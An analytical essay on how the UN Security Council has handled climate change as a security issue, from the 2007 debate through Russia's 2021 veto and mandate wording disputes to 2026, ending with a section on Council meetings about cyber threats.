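The United Kingdom held the presidency in April 2007 and proposed an open debate on energy, security and climate. China and Russia doubted that climate change fitted the Council's mandate. Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 2* (2007) describes how the United Kingdom reassured them by confining the debate to effects on security, accepting that other UN bodies came first and proposing no Council action. Members agreed to the plan on 3 April. In *Letter dated 5 April 2007* (2007), the British ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, recorded that the debate would have "no formal outcome".

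He attached a paper listing six dangers: border disputes as coastlines moved, migration, insecure energy supplies, shortages of water and farmland, social stress in poor countries, and humanitarian crises after extreme weather. According to the paper, power struggles, ideology, ethnic tension and inequality would probably remain the immediate causes of war, and climate change could make them worse. Researchers reached much the same view twelve years later.

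Developing countries protested despite the promise that the debate would have no outcome. In *Letter dated 12 April 2007*, the Cuban diplomat Núñez Mordoche (2007) complained on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, about the Council's "continued and increasing encroachment" on other UN bodies. Pakistan's ambassador made the same complaint for the Group of 77 and China (2007), the main coalition of developing countries, in *Letter dated 16 April 2007*. He pointed out that governments already had a climate treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which gave the Council no role, and he hoped that the debate would not "create a precedent".

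Neither group was united. The Non-Aligned Movement's members on the Council were prepared to support the debate, and the movement had included climate change among peace and security issues in a September 2006 letter. More than 50 delegations spoke on 17 April, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (2007). China said the Council lacked the "professional competence" to handle climate change. But Papua New Guinea, speaking for the Pacific Islands Forum, said climate change threatened small islands as much as guns and bombs threatened large nations, and asked the Council to keep the issue under continuous review. Singapore did not want the Council to play a key role but could not deny it "some sort of a role".

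### The statement of July 2011

Four years later Germany used its presidency to hold a second debate, this time seeking an agreed text. Members' experts began negotiating on 8 July. China was content with a debate but thought the Council should reserve its formal powers for more explicit threats. Security Council Report's *Impact of Climate Change Debate* (2011) suggests that the drafters made the wording more general and responded to complaints about a proposed regular report by the Secretary-General.

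Members still had no agreement when the debate opened on 20 July. According to Security Council Report, the American ambassador, Susan Rice, told them that failure to agree on even a simple statement would be "pathetic" and "a dereliction of duty". Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon said that climate change was itself a threat to international peace and security, as well as making other threats worse. President Marcus Stephen of Nauru, speaking for Pacific island states, asked the Council to recognise this formally and to request a special representative on climate and security. Argentina, for the Group of 77 (2011), asked whether anyone could seriously propose "a militarized response" to migration. Weinlich (2011), a researcher at the German Development Institute, observed that the speakers were almost more interested in whether the Council was the right place for the discussion than in the discussion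 itself.

The members finished negotiating during the debate, and Germany's ambassador read out the statement that afternoon. The full text is in the United Nations' *Security Council, in Statement, Says 'Contextual Information' on Possible Security Implications* (2011). The Council was concerned that climate change might eventually "aggravate certain existing threats" to peace. This is weaker than its wording on AIDS in 2000, because it describes climate change only as worsening threats that already existed. The Council also said that losing territory to rising seas might have security implications, particularly for small low-lying islands. It recognised that the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council were responsible for climate change as a development issue, and called the UNFCCC "the key instrument" for addressing it.

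The one practical request was for the Secretary-General to include "contextual information" on climate change in his reports where it drove conflict, hampered Council mandates or endangered the consolidation of peace. Members reused, almost word for word, a sentence they had recently approved about social and economic issues. Security Council Report found that UN officials did little about the request for years, partly because they lacked the capacity.

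China or Russia could have blocked the statement by withholding consent. Rice's public criticism may have made doing so more embarrassing, but the sceptics had also got much of what they wanted, since the text created no new post or regular report.

### More debates, and Germany's draft of 2020

The Council held its next formal debate devoted to climate and security in July 2018. After that, debates became frequent.

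| Date | Held by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | United Kingdom | Energy, security and climate |
| July 2011 | Germany | Impact of climate change |
| July 2018 | Sweden | Climate-related security risks |
| January 2019 | Dominican Republic | Climate-related disasters |
| July 2020 | Germany | Climate and security |
| September 2020 | Niger | Humanitarian effects of environmental degradation |
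| February 2021 | United Kingdom | Reducing emissions and building resilience |
| September 2021 | Ireland | Climate and security |
| December 2021 | Niger | Terrorism and climate change |

Only the 2011 debate produced a text. The later debates were signature events, and they continued because supporters planned for members leaving the Council. Between December 2017 and April 2020, supporters also held three Arria-formula meetings. These had many co-sponsors, including governments about to join the Council. In August 2018, Germany and Nauru founded a Group of Friends on Climate and Security, open to states outside the Council. It grew from 27 members to 57 by May 2021.

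Germany had promised to make climate change a priority when it campaigned for its 2019–2020 Council term. In 2020 it spent several weeks drafting a resolution with Belgium, the Dominican Republic, Estonia, France, Niger, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tunisia, the United Kingdom and Viet Nam. These ten members had more than the nine votes needed, so the draft's chances depended on whether China, Russia or the United States would veto it. Indonesia and South Africa also had doubts. South Africa apparently feared that the Council would eventually try to legislate on the environment.

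The United States, under President Donald Trump, opposed the draft most strongly. Its ambassador, Kelly Craft, reportedly said that her mission had orders from Washington to block any general text. *Can the UN Security Council Agree on a Climate Security Resolution?*, a Crisis Group analysis (Pradhan, Eberle and Gowan, 2021), reports that American officials made clear they would veto the draft and that this was decisive for Germany. Germany shelved the text well before its debate on 24 July. China and Russia also opposed the draft but never had to show how they would vote.

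Germany and its partners settled for an informal expert group, which no one could veto, where Council members could discuss climate risks in particular countries. China and Russia objected that the Council had not decided to create it. The founders therefore called it the Informal Expert Group "of Members of the Security Council", rather than "of the Security Council", to show that it had no formal status. All fifteen members attended its first meeting, on Somalia, in November 2020, although China and Russia insisted that they had not joined the group. Russia stayed away from the next two meetings.

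### What Ireland and Niger proposed in 2021

President Joe Biden reversed the American position in early 2021, which removed the obstacle that had stopped Germany. The United States joined the expert group in March and the Group of Friends in April. Ireland and Niger, the expert group's chairs, led work on a new draft based on the German one, with help from Kenya and Norway. According to Pradhan and colleagues, every Council member except China, India and Russia took part in these early talks.

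The final draft, published by the UN Security Council (2021), has 17 operative paragraphs and is mostly about information. The Council would have asked the Secretary-General to make climate-related security risk "a central component" of the UN's strategies for preventing conflict. He would also have had to report within two years on the security effects of climate change in countries and regions already on the Council's agenda, and to check that peacekeeping staff had suitable training within existing resources. UN missions would have considered climate risks within their existing mandates. The Council would have "decided" only to remain seized of the matter. The draft contains no obligations on emissions.

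In the preamble, the Council would have acknowledged that droughts, floods, storms and rising seas could cause food shortages and displacement, potentially leading to social tension and "posing a key risk to global peace, security, and stability". It would also have named the UNFCCC and the Paris Agreement as the primary forums for negotiating the global response to climate change.

The drafters asked for less than Germany had in 2020, though for more than the Council had agreed in 2011.

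| | Statement of 2011 | German draft of 2020 | Irish-Nigerien draft of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Background in existing reports | A report within six months, then every two years | One report within two years, and information in mission reports |
| UN envoy | None | A special representative | Dropped before the vote |
| Field staff | None | Climate advisers in relevant missions | Encouragement to deploy such staff where appropriate |
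| Result | Agreed by all fifteen members | Shelved after an American veto threat | Vetoed by Russia |

### The negotiations

Ireland and Niger circulated their first draft after Ireland's debate on 23 September 2021. Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021) reports that members split at the negotiating session on 11 October. Twelve supported a more systematic approach to climate risks and requested only minor changes. China voiced "strong reservations", India also doubted that the Council needed to be involved, and Russia said it would no longer engage on the text.

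On 29 November the sponsors put a draft under silence procedure. China, India and Russia objected in nearly identical letters. They argued that there was "no clear scientific background for equating climate change with security concerns". They also said that the UNFCCC, whose 197 parties decide by consensus, was the proper forum, and that it would be unfair for a small group of states to impose its position on everyone else. The next day Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, told journalists that bringing climate to the Council and trying to use Chapter VII "might be very dangerous".

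The sponsors met Russian diplomats several times between 30 November and 3 December, and apparently met all three objectors on 6 December. They seem to have wanted to win support for the draft rather than renegotiate it, but they made one concession, deleting an invitation to the Secretary-General to consider appointing a special representative. Pradhan and colleagues had predicted in October that this proposal could be traded away, but also that concessions on details would hardly sway a government opposed to the whole idea. The second prediction proved right, since the deletion won no votes as far as the record shows.

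On 9 December Russia circulated a draft presidential statement on the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, as an alternative to the Irish-Nigerien draft. The Russian text mentioned the effects of "environmental deterioration, including climate change" on stability there, alongside problems such as terrorism. Much of its wording came from texts the Council had already adopted. By the day of the vote, China, India and Russia were presenting it as a joint draft resolution. Most members would not consider it as a substitute, though some seemed willing to discuss it separately. Also on 9 December, President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger chaired a debate at which most of the 60 speakers supported the Irish-Nigerien draft.

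### The vote of 13 December

Estonia, France, Ireland, Kenya, Mexico, Niger, Norway, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tunisia, the United Kingdom, the United States and Viet Nam voted in favour. India and Russia voted against, and China abstained. Russia had not previously vetoed a resolution on a global theme, according to Pradhan and colleagues.

The UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021) records the objections of Russia, India and China. The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, rejected a "generic, automatic connection" between climate change and security. He said the resolution could become a pretext for putting almost any country on the Council's agenda, since climate change affects them all. India said that the Council neither worked by consensus nor reflected the interests of developing countries, and that several of its members had contributed most to global warming. China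 complained that the draft ignored rich countries' unmet promises of money and technology, and suggested, perhaps not entirely seriously, that the Council monitor those promises.

Nebenzia also accused the sponsors of refusing to listen, while Ireland's ambassador, Geraldine Byrne Nason, stressed that there had been months of consultations. Both had a point, since the sponsors had drafted the text without the three sceptics and did not reopen it in December, and Russia had stopped negotiating two months earlier.

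Nebenzia described the 80 UN members that had not sponsored the draft as not supporting it. This was misleading, because France, Kenya and Viet Nam were among the 80 and had just voted in favour. Some other governments had tried to sponsor it after the deadline, according to Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021). The 113 sponsors included nine Council members and 26 of the 54 African states. Only the 2014 Ebola resolution had attracted more sponsors.

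The UN's press release on the meeting, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*, twice wrongly describes the Council as acting under Chapter VII when it rejected the draft. The draft does not mention Chapter VII or determine that there is a threat to the peace, and according to the verbatim record the President did not mention Chapter VII when he called the vote or announced the result. Anyone relying on the press release could conclude that the draft would have opened the way to the coercive measures India and Russia had warned about. The press release, which is not an official record, also gives the number of co-sponsors as 131 in one place.

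The news report *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security* (Peltz, 2021) described the draft as casting climate change as a threat to international peace and security, although the sponsors had written only "key risk". Some supporters did use the word "threat". Estonia spoke of "a clear and serious threat", and Byrne Nason called climate change's effect on insecurity "a real and present threat". Such speeches probably made it harder to convince sceptics that the sponsors wanted only better analysis.

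### What research says about climate and conflict

In their letters, the three objectors raised a question that researchers had argued about for years. In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) tried to establish what experts from different disciplines could agree on. They conducted long, structured interviews with participants who included some of the fiercest opponents in earlier disputes, according to New Security Beat, a website on environment and security.

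The experts in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries. They judged other causes much more influential, especially poverty and weak states, and said the way climate leads to conflict remained "a key uncertainty". According to the paper's summary, their best estimates, which were based on judgement, were that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 per cent of conflict risk over the past century. They expected the risk to rise as climate change intensified.

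Literature reviews have reached similar conclusions. Security Council Report cites one by Sakaguchi and colleagues, who found that 62.3 per cent of the studies they examined linked climate variables to more conflict. Counting studies this way gives weak and strong ones equal weight, and the reviewers also wanted more research on causes. A more recent review, *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, concludes that most experts now agree, and most studies find, that climate change raises the risk of violence, though it is usually not the main cause. Several older studies found no general association. Newer ones use more detailed data and account for local conditions, and many find a link, mainly in places already prone to violence.

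This review focuses on four ways climate change might contribute to conflict: economic shocks, falling farm output, competition for natural resources, and migration. *Modelling armed conflict risk under climate change with machine learning* notes that scientists increasingly accept that climate change raises the risk of conflict in certain circumstances, but have not yet agreed on the causal connections.

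China's statement after the vote matched this research more closely than the letter it had sent two weeks earlier. It accepted that climate change could affect peace and security but said that how it did so was "far from clear". The letters objected to "equating" climate change with security concerns, which the draft did not do. The sponsors had written of climate change "exacerbating, prolonging or contributing to" the risk of conflict. Byrne Nason also overstated her side's case when she called the data "compelling", though she added that the Council needed to understand the link better.

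The evidence gives some support to China's preference for discussing climate change country by country, because the effects depend heavily on local conditions. It also supports the report that Ireland and Niger requested, which would have covered particular countries and regions. In 2000 the Council had less research on AIDS and conflict than it later had on climate change and conflict, yet China and Russia voted for a resolution saying that the pandemic might threaten stability. Scientific uncertainty gave opponents of the climate draft a respectable argument, but their fear of widening the Council's powers probably mattered more.

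### The decision to force a vote

Ireland and Niger knew that a veto was possible. They were also running out of time, because Niger's presidency and its Council term both ended on 31 December. New members would join in January, which would mean new negotiations, and one of them, Brazil, shared the sceptics' doubts. But the deadline was less pressing than it looked, because the other four incoming members, Albania, Gabon, Ghana and the United Arab Emirates, had all sponsored the draft. The sponsors would have lost Niger's leadership by waiting, but they would still have had a majority of eleven votes in 2022 if every country had kept the same position.

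France and Kenya had reservations about going ahead. France feared that a veto would set back the Council's work on climate and urged Ireland to avoid a showdown, while the United States seems to have favoured a tougher line towards Russia. Kenya told the meeting that it wanted consensus, as in the UNFCCC, and so had not sponsored the draft. It was also angry about the climate summit in Glasgow the previous month, where rich countries' offers of money had disappointed developing countries. Its ambassador, Martin Kimani, asked what some of the draft's strongest supporters hoped to achieve in New York that they had been unwilling to promise in Glasgow.

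Crisis Group's *Time for the UN Security Council to Act on Climate Security* (2021), published six days before the vote, argued for holding it and urged governments to co-sponsor the draft, partly to discourage members from blocking it. The paper acknowledged that a bitter vote might disrupt talks on particular countries, and reported that India had already opposed climate wording in at least two regional resolutions that autumn. But it suggested that fears of disruption might be exaggerated, since the permanent members often fought over general resolutions and then returned to practical cooperation.

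The pressure may have worked on China, which had presented itself as a leader on climate change. Other members warned it that a veto would damage that reputation, and it abstained despite having formally objected two weeks earlier. Supporters had hoped that Russia would then let the draft through, but Russia had invested less in climate diplomacy and used its veto more readily. It did not mind standing alone, so the draft's 113 sponsors did little to sway it.

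After the vote, Crisis Group called the result a significant setback. Florian Krampe and Cedric de Coning, writing for SIPRI (2021), a peace research institute in Stockholm, thought the veto was predictable. They saw the draft as mainly symbolic, meant to establish climate security on the Council's agenda as resolution 1325 had done for women, peace and security in 2000. They thought the vote showed that the opponents were a minority, but that it might also have hardened the opponents' position and made stronger climate wording in country resolutions more difficult to get. They argued that the two sides had been talking past each other and that supporters needed to engage more with the objections. They cited a decision on climate cooperation that Russia had accepted that month in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe as evidence that it could be persuaded.

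Krampe and de Coning expected the veto to delay a general resolution by "another year or two", but the Council has still not adopted one. They argued more convincingly that much of the work didn't need a resolution. The expert group could go on meeting, and governments could pay for climate advisers in UN missions.

The decision to force a vote looks like a mistake, though a defensible one. The sponsors gained a public list of supporters and learned that China would not veto a modest text. They could have collected signatures without a vote, though governments might have been slower to sign a draft with no deadline. The vote also gave Russia an occasion to commit itself publicly against any general resolution. Postponing it would have kept the draft under consideration, but there is little sign that Russia would have changed its mind.

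Accepting the Sahel text would have been safer but offered little, because in 2021 Russia was proposing mostly old wording about a region where the Council had already acknowledged the effects of climate change. In 2014, by contrast, the United States had obtained Russia's agreement on Ebola by adding the words "in Africa" to a new finding.

France had previously suggested the General Assembly as another option. Russia could not have blocked a text there, and Crisis Group noted that the Assembly could request a broader study that included countries outside the Council's agenda. But the sponsors would have had to start new negotiations for a text that would probably attract less attention. Crisis Group expected them to keep seeking references to climate in the mandates of individual missions. China had said after the vote that the Council should continue to deal with climate change in this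 way.

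## Adding climate risk to country mandates without a general resolution

Supporters of a general resolution also got climate change into Council texts by adding a sentence on climate risk to country mandates, the resolutions that set the tasks of UN missions. They were doing this well before Russia's veto in December 2021. Jamaica had supported doing much the same for HIV in 2000.

Most mandates last about a year, after which the Council has to renew them or let the mission end. A government is unlikely to veto a whole peacekeeping mission because it dislikes one sentence about drought. The next year's drafter normally starts from the existing text, so opponents have to argue for removing words they have already accepted. But adding climate language this way works only where the Council already has a mission or issues regular texts. It offers little to the Pacific island states that asked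 for the Council's attention in 2007 and 2011, because they host no UN missions.

### From Lake Chad to a standard sentence

In its early references to climate change in regional texts, the Council did not ask anyone to act. In a December 2012 statement on the Sahel, for example, the Council expressed concern about security problems that were "inter-related" with development issues and with the "adverse effects of climate and ecological changes". It repeated this wording, with small variations, until 2016.

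In March 2017 Council members visited the Lake Chad region, where the armed group Boko Haram was active. President Mahamadou Issoufou of Niger told them that the lake had lost 90 per cent of its surface since the 1960s, and that he did not believe Boko Haram would have "taken root" without that loss. Most researchers would not make so strong a claim, but according to Security Council Report, the argument seemed to impress a number of members.

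On 31 March 2017 the Council adopted resolution 2349 on the Lake Chad Basin. In paragraph 26, it recognised that climate change, "among other factors", was harming stability through drought, water scarcity and food shortages, and emphasised "the need for adequate risk assessments and risk management strategies" by governments and the UN. The Council had used almost the same words about West Africa and the Sahel in a presidential statement on 20 January, so the wording on risk assessments did not come from its visit to the region. But the resolution became the model for later texts. The words "among other factors" probably helped, since they let members acknowledge climate change without deciding how much it mattered compared with poverty or bad government.

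Drafters went further in July 2018, when the Council renewed the mission in Darfur. It asked the UN and Sudan to carry out risk assessments and the Secretary-General to report on them "as appropriate". It made the same requests for Somalia in March 2019. Sweden and the Netherlands began this systematic effort, and later Council members continued it. In June 2021 the Irish government said it was seeking risk assessments in peacekeeping renewals "where relevant", according to the Irish parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2021).

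The Council could also weaken climate wording it had already adopted. In June 2018 it added to the Mali mandate an operative paragraph on taking the security effects of climate change into account. A year later it kept only a reference in the preamble, where "climate change" had moved from the start of a list of hazards to the end, after "energy access". The United States, under President Donald Trump, was contesting climate wording in some country texts at the time, which may explain the change.

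### How far the wording spread

Security Council Report lists 43 Council texts from July 2009 to May 2021 that mention climate change. The table counts all of them except a 2020 letter renewing the mandate of the UN's West Africa office.

| Period | Resolutions | Presidential statements |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2016 | 1 | 8 |
| 2017 | 1 | 2 |
| 2018 | 5 | 3 |
| 2019 | 6 | 2 |
| 2020 | 6 | 2 |
| January to May 2021 | 4 | 2 |

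Of the 23 resolutions, seven mention climate change in their operative paragraphs and sixteen only in the preamble. Missions are more likely to get staff and money for work that appears in the operative part, so counting all 23 overstates what the Council asked for.

Until 2021, all the country and regional texts on the list concerned Africa. Attempts to add climate wording on Haiti in 2019 and Iraq in 2020 failed. The Council then included a brief reference in its January 2021 resolution on Cyprus and a fuller one in its May 2021 resolution on Iraq. The United States, the penholder on Iraq, had changed its position under President Joe Biden. The Iraq text also respected sovereignty by providing for UN help with risk assessments "upon the request of the Government of Iraq". Even India, which voted against the general resolution that December, had accepted a call for risk assessments in South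 Sudan in March.

By May 2021 the list covered ten UN missions and regional offices that were still operating. *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (Kyed and Chambers 2026), a brief for the Danish Institute for International Studies, reported that eleven missions had climate wording. The two counts may use different rules, but the missions included had changed considerably. Those in Mali, Sudan and Iraq had closed, while others had joined the list, including the force in Abyei, an area disputed by Sudan and South Sudan, which had climate wording by November 2024.

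Security Council Report found that references to climate change in mandates remained largely intact in 2022, despite the 2021 veto, although a few members blocked several presidential statements that year. This is partly because presidential statements, unlike mandates, need the consent of all fifteen members.

### The supporting machinery

Diplomats needed evidence to defend these sentences, and missions needed staff to act on them. From 2018, supporters created several bodies to help with both, none of which required a Council decision.

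The Climate Security Mechanism is a small UN team that studies climate risks and works directly with missions. The UN's political department, development programme and environment programme founded it in 2018. The peace operations department has since joined them, according to *Integrating climate change mitigation and adaptation strategies into peace operations* (2025), a background paper. The team gives UN staff data sources and a checklist of climate questions for analysing conflicts. It also helped officials begin acting on the Council's 2011 request for background information on climate. Governments fund the team voluntarily.

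The Informal Expert Group, formed in 2020, lets Council diplomats question officials from a particular mission. At its April 2021 meeting, the deputy head of the South Sudan mission described how floods and drought were raising the risk of conflict, and what the mission was doing to calm disputes between herders and farmers. The group's founders wanted the UN's political department to run its secretariat. China and Russia objected to this use of UN staff, and in 2021 the co-chairs, Ireland and Niger, did the work themselves.

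The Group of Friends on Climate and Security connects this work to governments outside the Council. It has two standing agenda items, one on the Climate Security Mechanism and one on the Council, for which a co-chair of the expert group briefs the members.

The first full-time climate adviser based in a UN mission arrived in Somalia in autumn 2020, trained Somali officials and UN staff, and advised mediators when environmental problems were worsening a dispute. In May 2021 the UN was preparing to send a second specialist to help settle a dispute over land and grazing between two sub-clans. The Somalia mission was still the only one with a full-time adviser, though the regional offices for West Africa and Central Africa were each recruiting one. Voluntary contributions paid for all three posts.

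Supporters also had to arrange successors for departing elected members. When Germany left the Council at the end of 2020, Ireland and Norway both wanted its place as co-chair of the expert group, and agreed to serve for a year each. Successive elected members have also made joint pledges on climate, peace and security. Turnover can also help supporters. *Climate Change in the Security Council* (The Global Observatory, January 2023) noted that the Council had lost strong advocates in Ireland, Kenya and Norway, but had also lost an outspoken opponent, India, and gained likely supporters such as Ecuador, Malta and Switzerland.

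Moe (2024) pointed out in *From silos to synergies* that the Council had no climate resolution and no dedicated budget for work on climate risk, yet the work advanced through cooperation in missions and regions. The lack of a budget left it dependent on a few donors.

### The American reversal

The United States turned against climate wording again when Trump returned to office in 2025. At a Council meeting on 6 November that year, during Sierra Leone's presidency, the American delegate said that the United States wanted to bring the UN "back to basics", which for the Council meant work directly related to maintaining peace and security. China took a milder position, according to the United Nations' record of the meeting, *Highlighting Rapidly Growing Links between Climate and Conflict*. Its delegate said that climate disasters had amplified instability in the Sahel and Central Africa, and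 that the Council could examine such links in conflicts already on its agenda "on a case-by-case basis".

China came close to endorsing the country-by-country method. Russia still maintained that the link between climate change and conflict lacked scientific support. By late 2025 supporters found China easier to work with than the United States, a reversal since the 2021 vote. The Danish Institute for International Studies brief also describes American opposition as the bigger problem, partly because it comes with funding cuts.

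American opposition mattered most where the United States was the penholder. The table shows five renewals.

| Mission and date | Penholder | What happened to the climate wording | Vote (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan, May 2025 | United States | Changed in the first draft, then restored | 12, 0, 3 |
| Central African Republic, November 2025 | France | No dispute reported | 14, 0, 1 |
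| Abyei, November 2025 | United States | Partly deleted and partly reworded, then not fully restored | 12, 0, 3 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, December 2025 | France | Kept, despite requests to delete it | 15, 0, 0 |
| South Sudan, April 2026 | United States | Replaced | 13, 0, 2 |

In the first South Sudan draft of 2025, the United States replaced "climate change" with "environmental change" or "natural disasters". European and African members objected, along with Guyana, Panama and South Korea, and the original wording was restored, according to Security Council Report's *UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS)* (2025). ISS Today's *Was South Sudan a test for shaping US peace operations policy* linked the attempted changes to Trump's domestic policies on climate and gender.

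Six months later the United States deleted one climate reference from the Abyei draft and changed another to "environmental and seasonal factors". The African members and Guyana argued strongly for the old wording but did not get all of it back, according to Security Council Report's *UN Interim Security Force for Abyei* (2025).

The results were different when France was the penholder. According to Security Council Report's *Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2025), Russia and the United States both wanted the climate references removed, but Denmark and Slovenia insisted on them and France left them in. All fifteen members then voted for the resolution. In the talks on the Central African Republic, the United States concentrated on the length of the mandate and the number of troops, according to Security Council Report's *Central African Republic* (2025).

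In April 2026 the United States tried again to remove the term "climate change" from the South Sudan mandate, and succeeded. The adopted resolution refers to "environmental change, flooding and drought", although several members, including the four from the European Union, had asked for "climate change" to return. Security Council Report's *UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS)* (2026) describes other American proposals, to cut the troop ceiling from 17,000 to 7,000 and to remove the mission's work on elections. Other members got the proposed ceiling raised to 12,500 and saved the posts of advisers on protecting women and children. Climate wording was probably among the things they were more willing to give up.

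Those negotiations exposed a weakness in the method. Supporters of climate wording are unlikely to vote against a mission because the wording has been removed, just as opponents rarely veto a mission to remove it. After the Abyei vote, Guyana, speaking also for the three African members, said they had supported the resolution only to preserve the mission. They objected mainly to the new conditions for the mission's renewal, but the same reasoning applies to lost climate wording.

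The United States has also criticized the habit of repeating old mandates, which supporters of climate wording rely on. "Year after year after year, we just roll the mandate over," an American delegate complained about South Sudan, according to a United Nations transcript.

### Whether the words "climate change" matter

The new South Sudan wording may be a smaller loss than it appears. Three months before that vote, the Danish Institute for International Studies brief suggested that in some contexts supporters should refer to floods, droughts or food shortages instead of climate change. A mission can move patrols away from flooded roads or mediate between herders in a drought without naming climate change as the cause. The brief also recommended protecting existing mandates instead of seeking another general resolution.

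But choosing a narrower phrase to win agreement is different from having to accept it in place of an older one. In 2025 some members worried that the American alternatives would set an undesirable precedent for later negotiations. Replacing "climate change" with "flooding and drought" still describes what a mission faces now, but removes a reason to expect worse. If the Council still asks for risk assessments and reports on them, the substitute wording preserves most of the method's value.

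### When missions shrink or close

Even well-drafted climate language has little effect without a mission to carry it out. The Council had asked for climate risk assessments in Mali, Sudan and Iraq, but all three governments wanted the UN missions to leave. When the missions closed, this work was no longer part of a mandate that the Council had to renew.

A mission can also end because the permanent members disagree. The Council did not renew its Western Sahara mission on 30 October 2026, as Xinhua reported in *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). Russia vetoed an American draft that would have changed the mission considerably, and its own draft, a simple one-year extension, got only three votes. The dispute, which wasn't about climate change, showed that members could no longer assume a routine renewal.

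Many of the remaining missions now have fewer people. The mission in South Sudan had 8,989 troops in April 2026, when its authorised ceiling was still 17,000. In November the Council cut the military ceiling in the Central African Republic by 2,046, to 12,000, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of UN peacekeeping mission in CAR* (2026). Because donors have funded climate advisers separately, cuts to a mission's budget don't necessarily eliminate their posts. But the advisers still depend on the mission's staff and transport to reach places where floods or drought are causing trouble.

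## Holding debates on cyber threats without an outcome

Supporters of Council action on cyber operations (the use of computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage other people's systems) have far less to cite than supporters of action on climate change, who had a presidential statement and dozens of country and regional texts even after Russia's veto. By March 2026, almost ten years of meetings on cyber operations had produced no general text. Estonia drafted one in 2021 but dropped it after sounding out other members. One obstacle was that governments had already been discussing the subject in the General Assembly for more than twenty years, at Russia's initiative.

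### Russia's head start in the General Assembly

In 1998 the General Assembly adopted a Russian resolution that asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on information security. It later requested a group of 15 government experts, the first of six such groups, which first met in 2004. According to Security Council Report, the process split after the fifth group failed to agree on a report in 2017. In 2018 the United States sponsored a resolution creating the sixth expert group, while Russia sponsored one creating a working group open to all UN members. Both bodies worked until 2021. A second open working group, chaired by Singapore, finished in July 2025 and recommended a permanent body, the Global Mechanism.

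The Global Mechanism held its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July 2026, chaired by El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a set of summaries by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), shows that governments were still arguing about procedure. Some had objected to certain outside organisations taking part, and others wanted all states to approve the officials López had chosen to lead two thematic groups.

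Through the Assembly process, governments have repeatedly affirmed that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to what states do in cyberspace, and have agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Under these norms, for example, a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, or knowingly let attackers operate from its territory. A directory of official contacts helps governments reach each other during a serious incident, and 121 states had named a contact by January 2026.

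Both sides at the Council have used these agreements to support their positions. Supporters of a Council role say that the Council would only reinforce what every government has already accepted. Russia replies that every government is already represented in an existing forum on the subject. At the 2021 debate its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that all states should discuss digital threats, "rather than a narrow group of technologically-advanced countries". In his speech, published as *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia*, he also accused Western governments of picking the most convenient parts of the Assembly's reports and presenting their own reading, especially on the use of force, as a global consensus. Russia would therefore oppose any attempt to revise those agreements through the Council.

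### From informal meetings to open debates

The table lists the main Council meetings on cyber threats up to the end of 2024.

| Date | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2016 | Arria-formula meeting | Terrorist attacks on critical infrastructure, including cyberattacks |
| 23 November 2016 | Arria-formula meeting | Cybersecurity and international peace |
| February 2017 | Open debate | Protecting critical infrastructure from terrorists |
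| 31 March 2017 | Arria-formula meeting | "Hybrid wars", which combine military and other means |
| 5 March 2020 | Closed consultations | The cyberattack on Georgia |
| 22 May 2020 | Arria-formula meeting | Cyber stability and conflict prevention |
| 26 August 2020 | Arria-formula meeting | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
| 29 June 2021 | Open debate | Cybersecurity |
| 20 December 2021 | Closed Arria-formula meeting | Harm to civilians |
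| 25 May 2023 | Arria-formula meeting | States' responsibility for attacks on critical infrastructure |
| 4 April 2024 | Arria-formula meeting | The changing cyber threat |
| 20 June 2024 | Open debate | The changing cyber threat |
| 8 November 2024 | Briefing | Ransomware attacks on hospitals |

Spain and Senegal organised the first meeting devoted entirely to cybersecurity, two days after Ukraine had raised cyberattacks at a meeting on terrorism. According to Security Council Report, the hosts wanted to discuss how digital technology might fuel political or military tension. Ukraine convened both 2017 meetings. Estonia and Indonesia hosted the two Arria-formula meetings of 2020.

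Prime Minister Kaja Kallas of Estonia chaired the Council's first formal meeting on cybersecurity, a debate held by video in June 2021. Members mostly repeated positions they had developed in the Assembly. Ireland's foreign minister described a recent attack on the country's public health system with ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment. The British minister said the Council should respond to cyber activity that worsened a conflict or caused humanitarian suffering as it would to a conventional threat. The minister also said the United Kingdom was developing its own cyber operations for military and national security purposes, according to the United Nations' *'Explosive' Growth of Digital Technologies Creating New Potential for Conflict*. China warned against an arms race in cyberspace and against unilateral measures.

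South Korea prepared for its 2024 debate by hosting an Arria-formula meeting with Japan and the United States in April. More than 30 delegations spoke, according to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, and members heard from a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. South Korea's ambassador then circulated the statements as a 109-page Council document that governments could cite, Hwang's *Security Council Arria-formula meeting on cybersecurity* (2024).

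Almost 70 speakers took part in the open debate on 20 June, and they spoke more about specific harm than speakers had in 2021. The head of the CyberPeace Institute, a Swiss non-governmental organisation, described an attack on satellite internet access in Ukraine in February 2022. The attack also cut off a German energy company's remote monitoring of more than 5,800 wind turbines. Secretary-General António Guterres cited an estimate that victims had paid $1.1 billion in ransoms in 2023. Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul of South Korea asked the Council to request regular reports on cyber threats, consider them under its existing agenda items and meet to discuss malicious activity, according to the United Nations' *Digital Breakthroughs Must Serve Betterment of People, Planet*.

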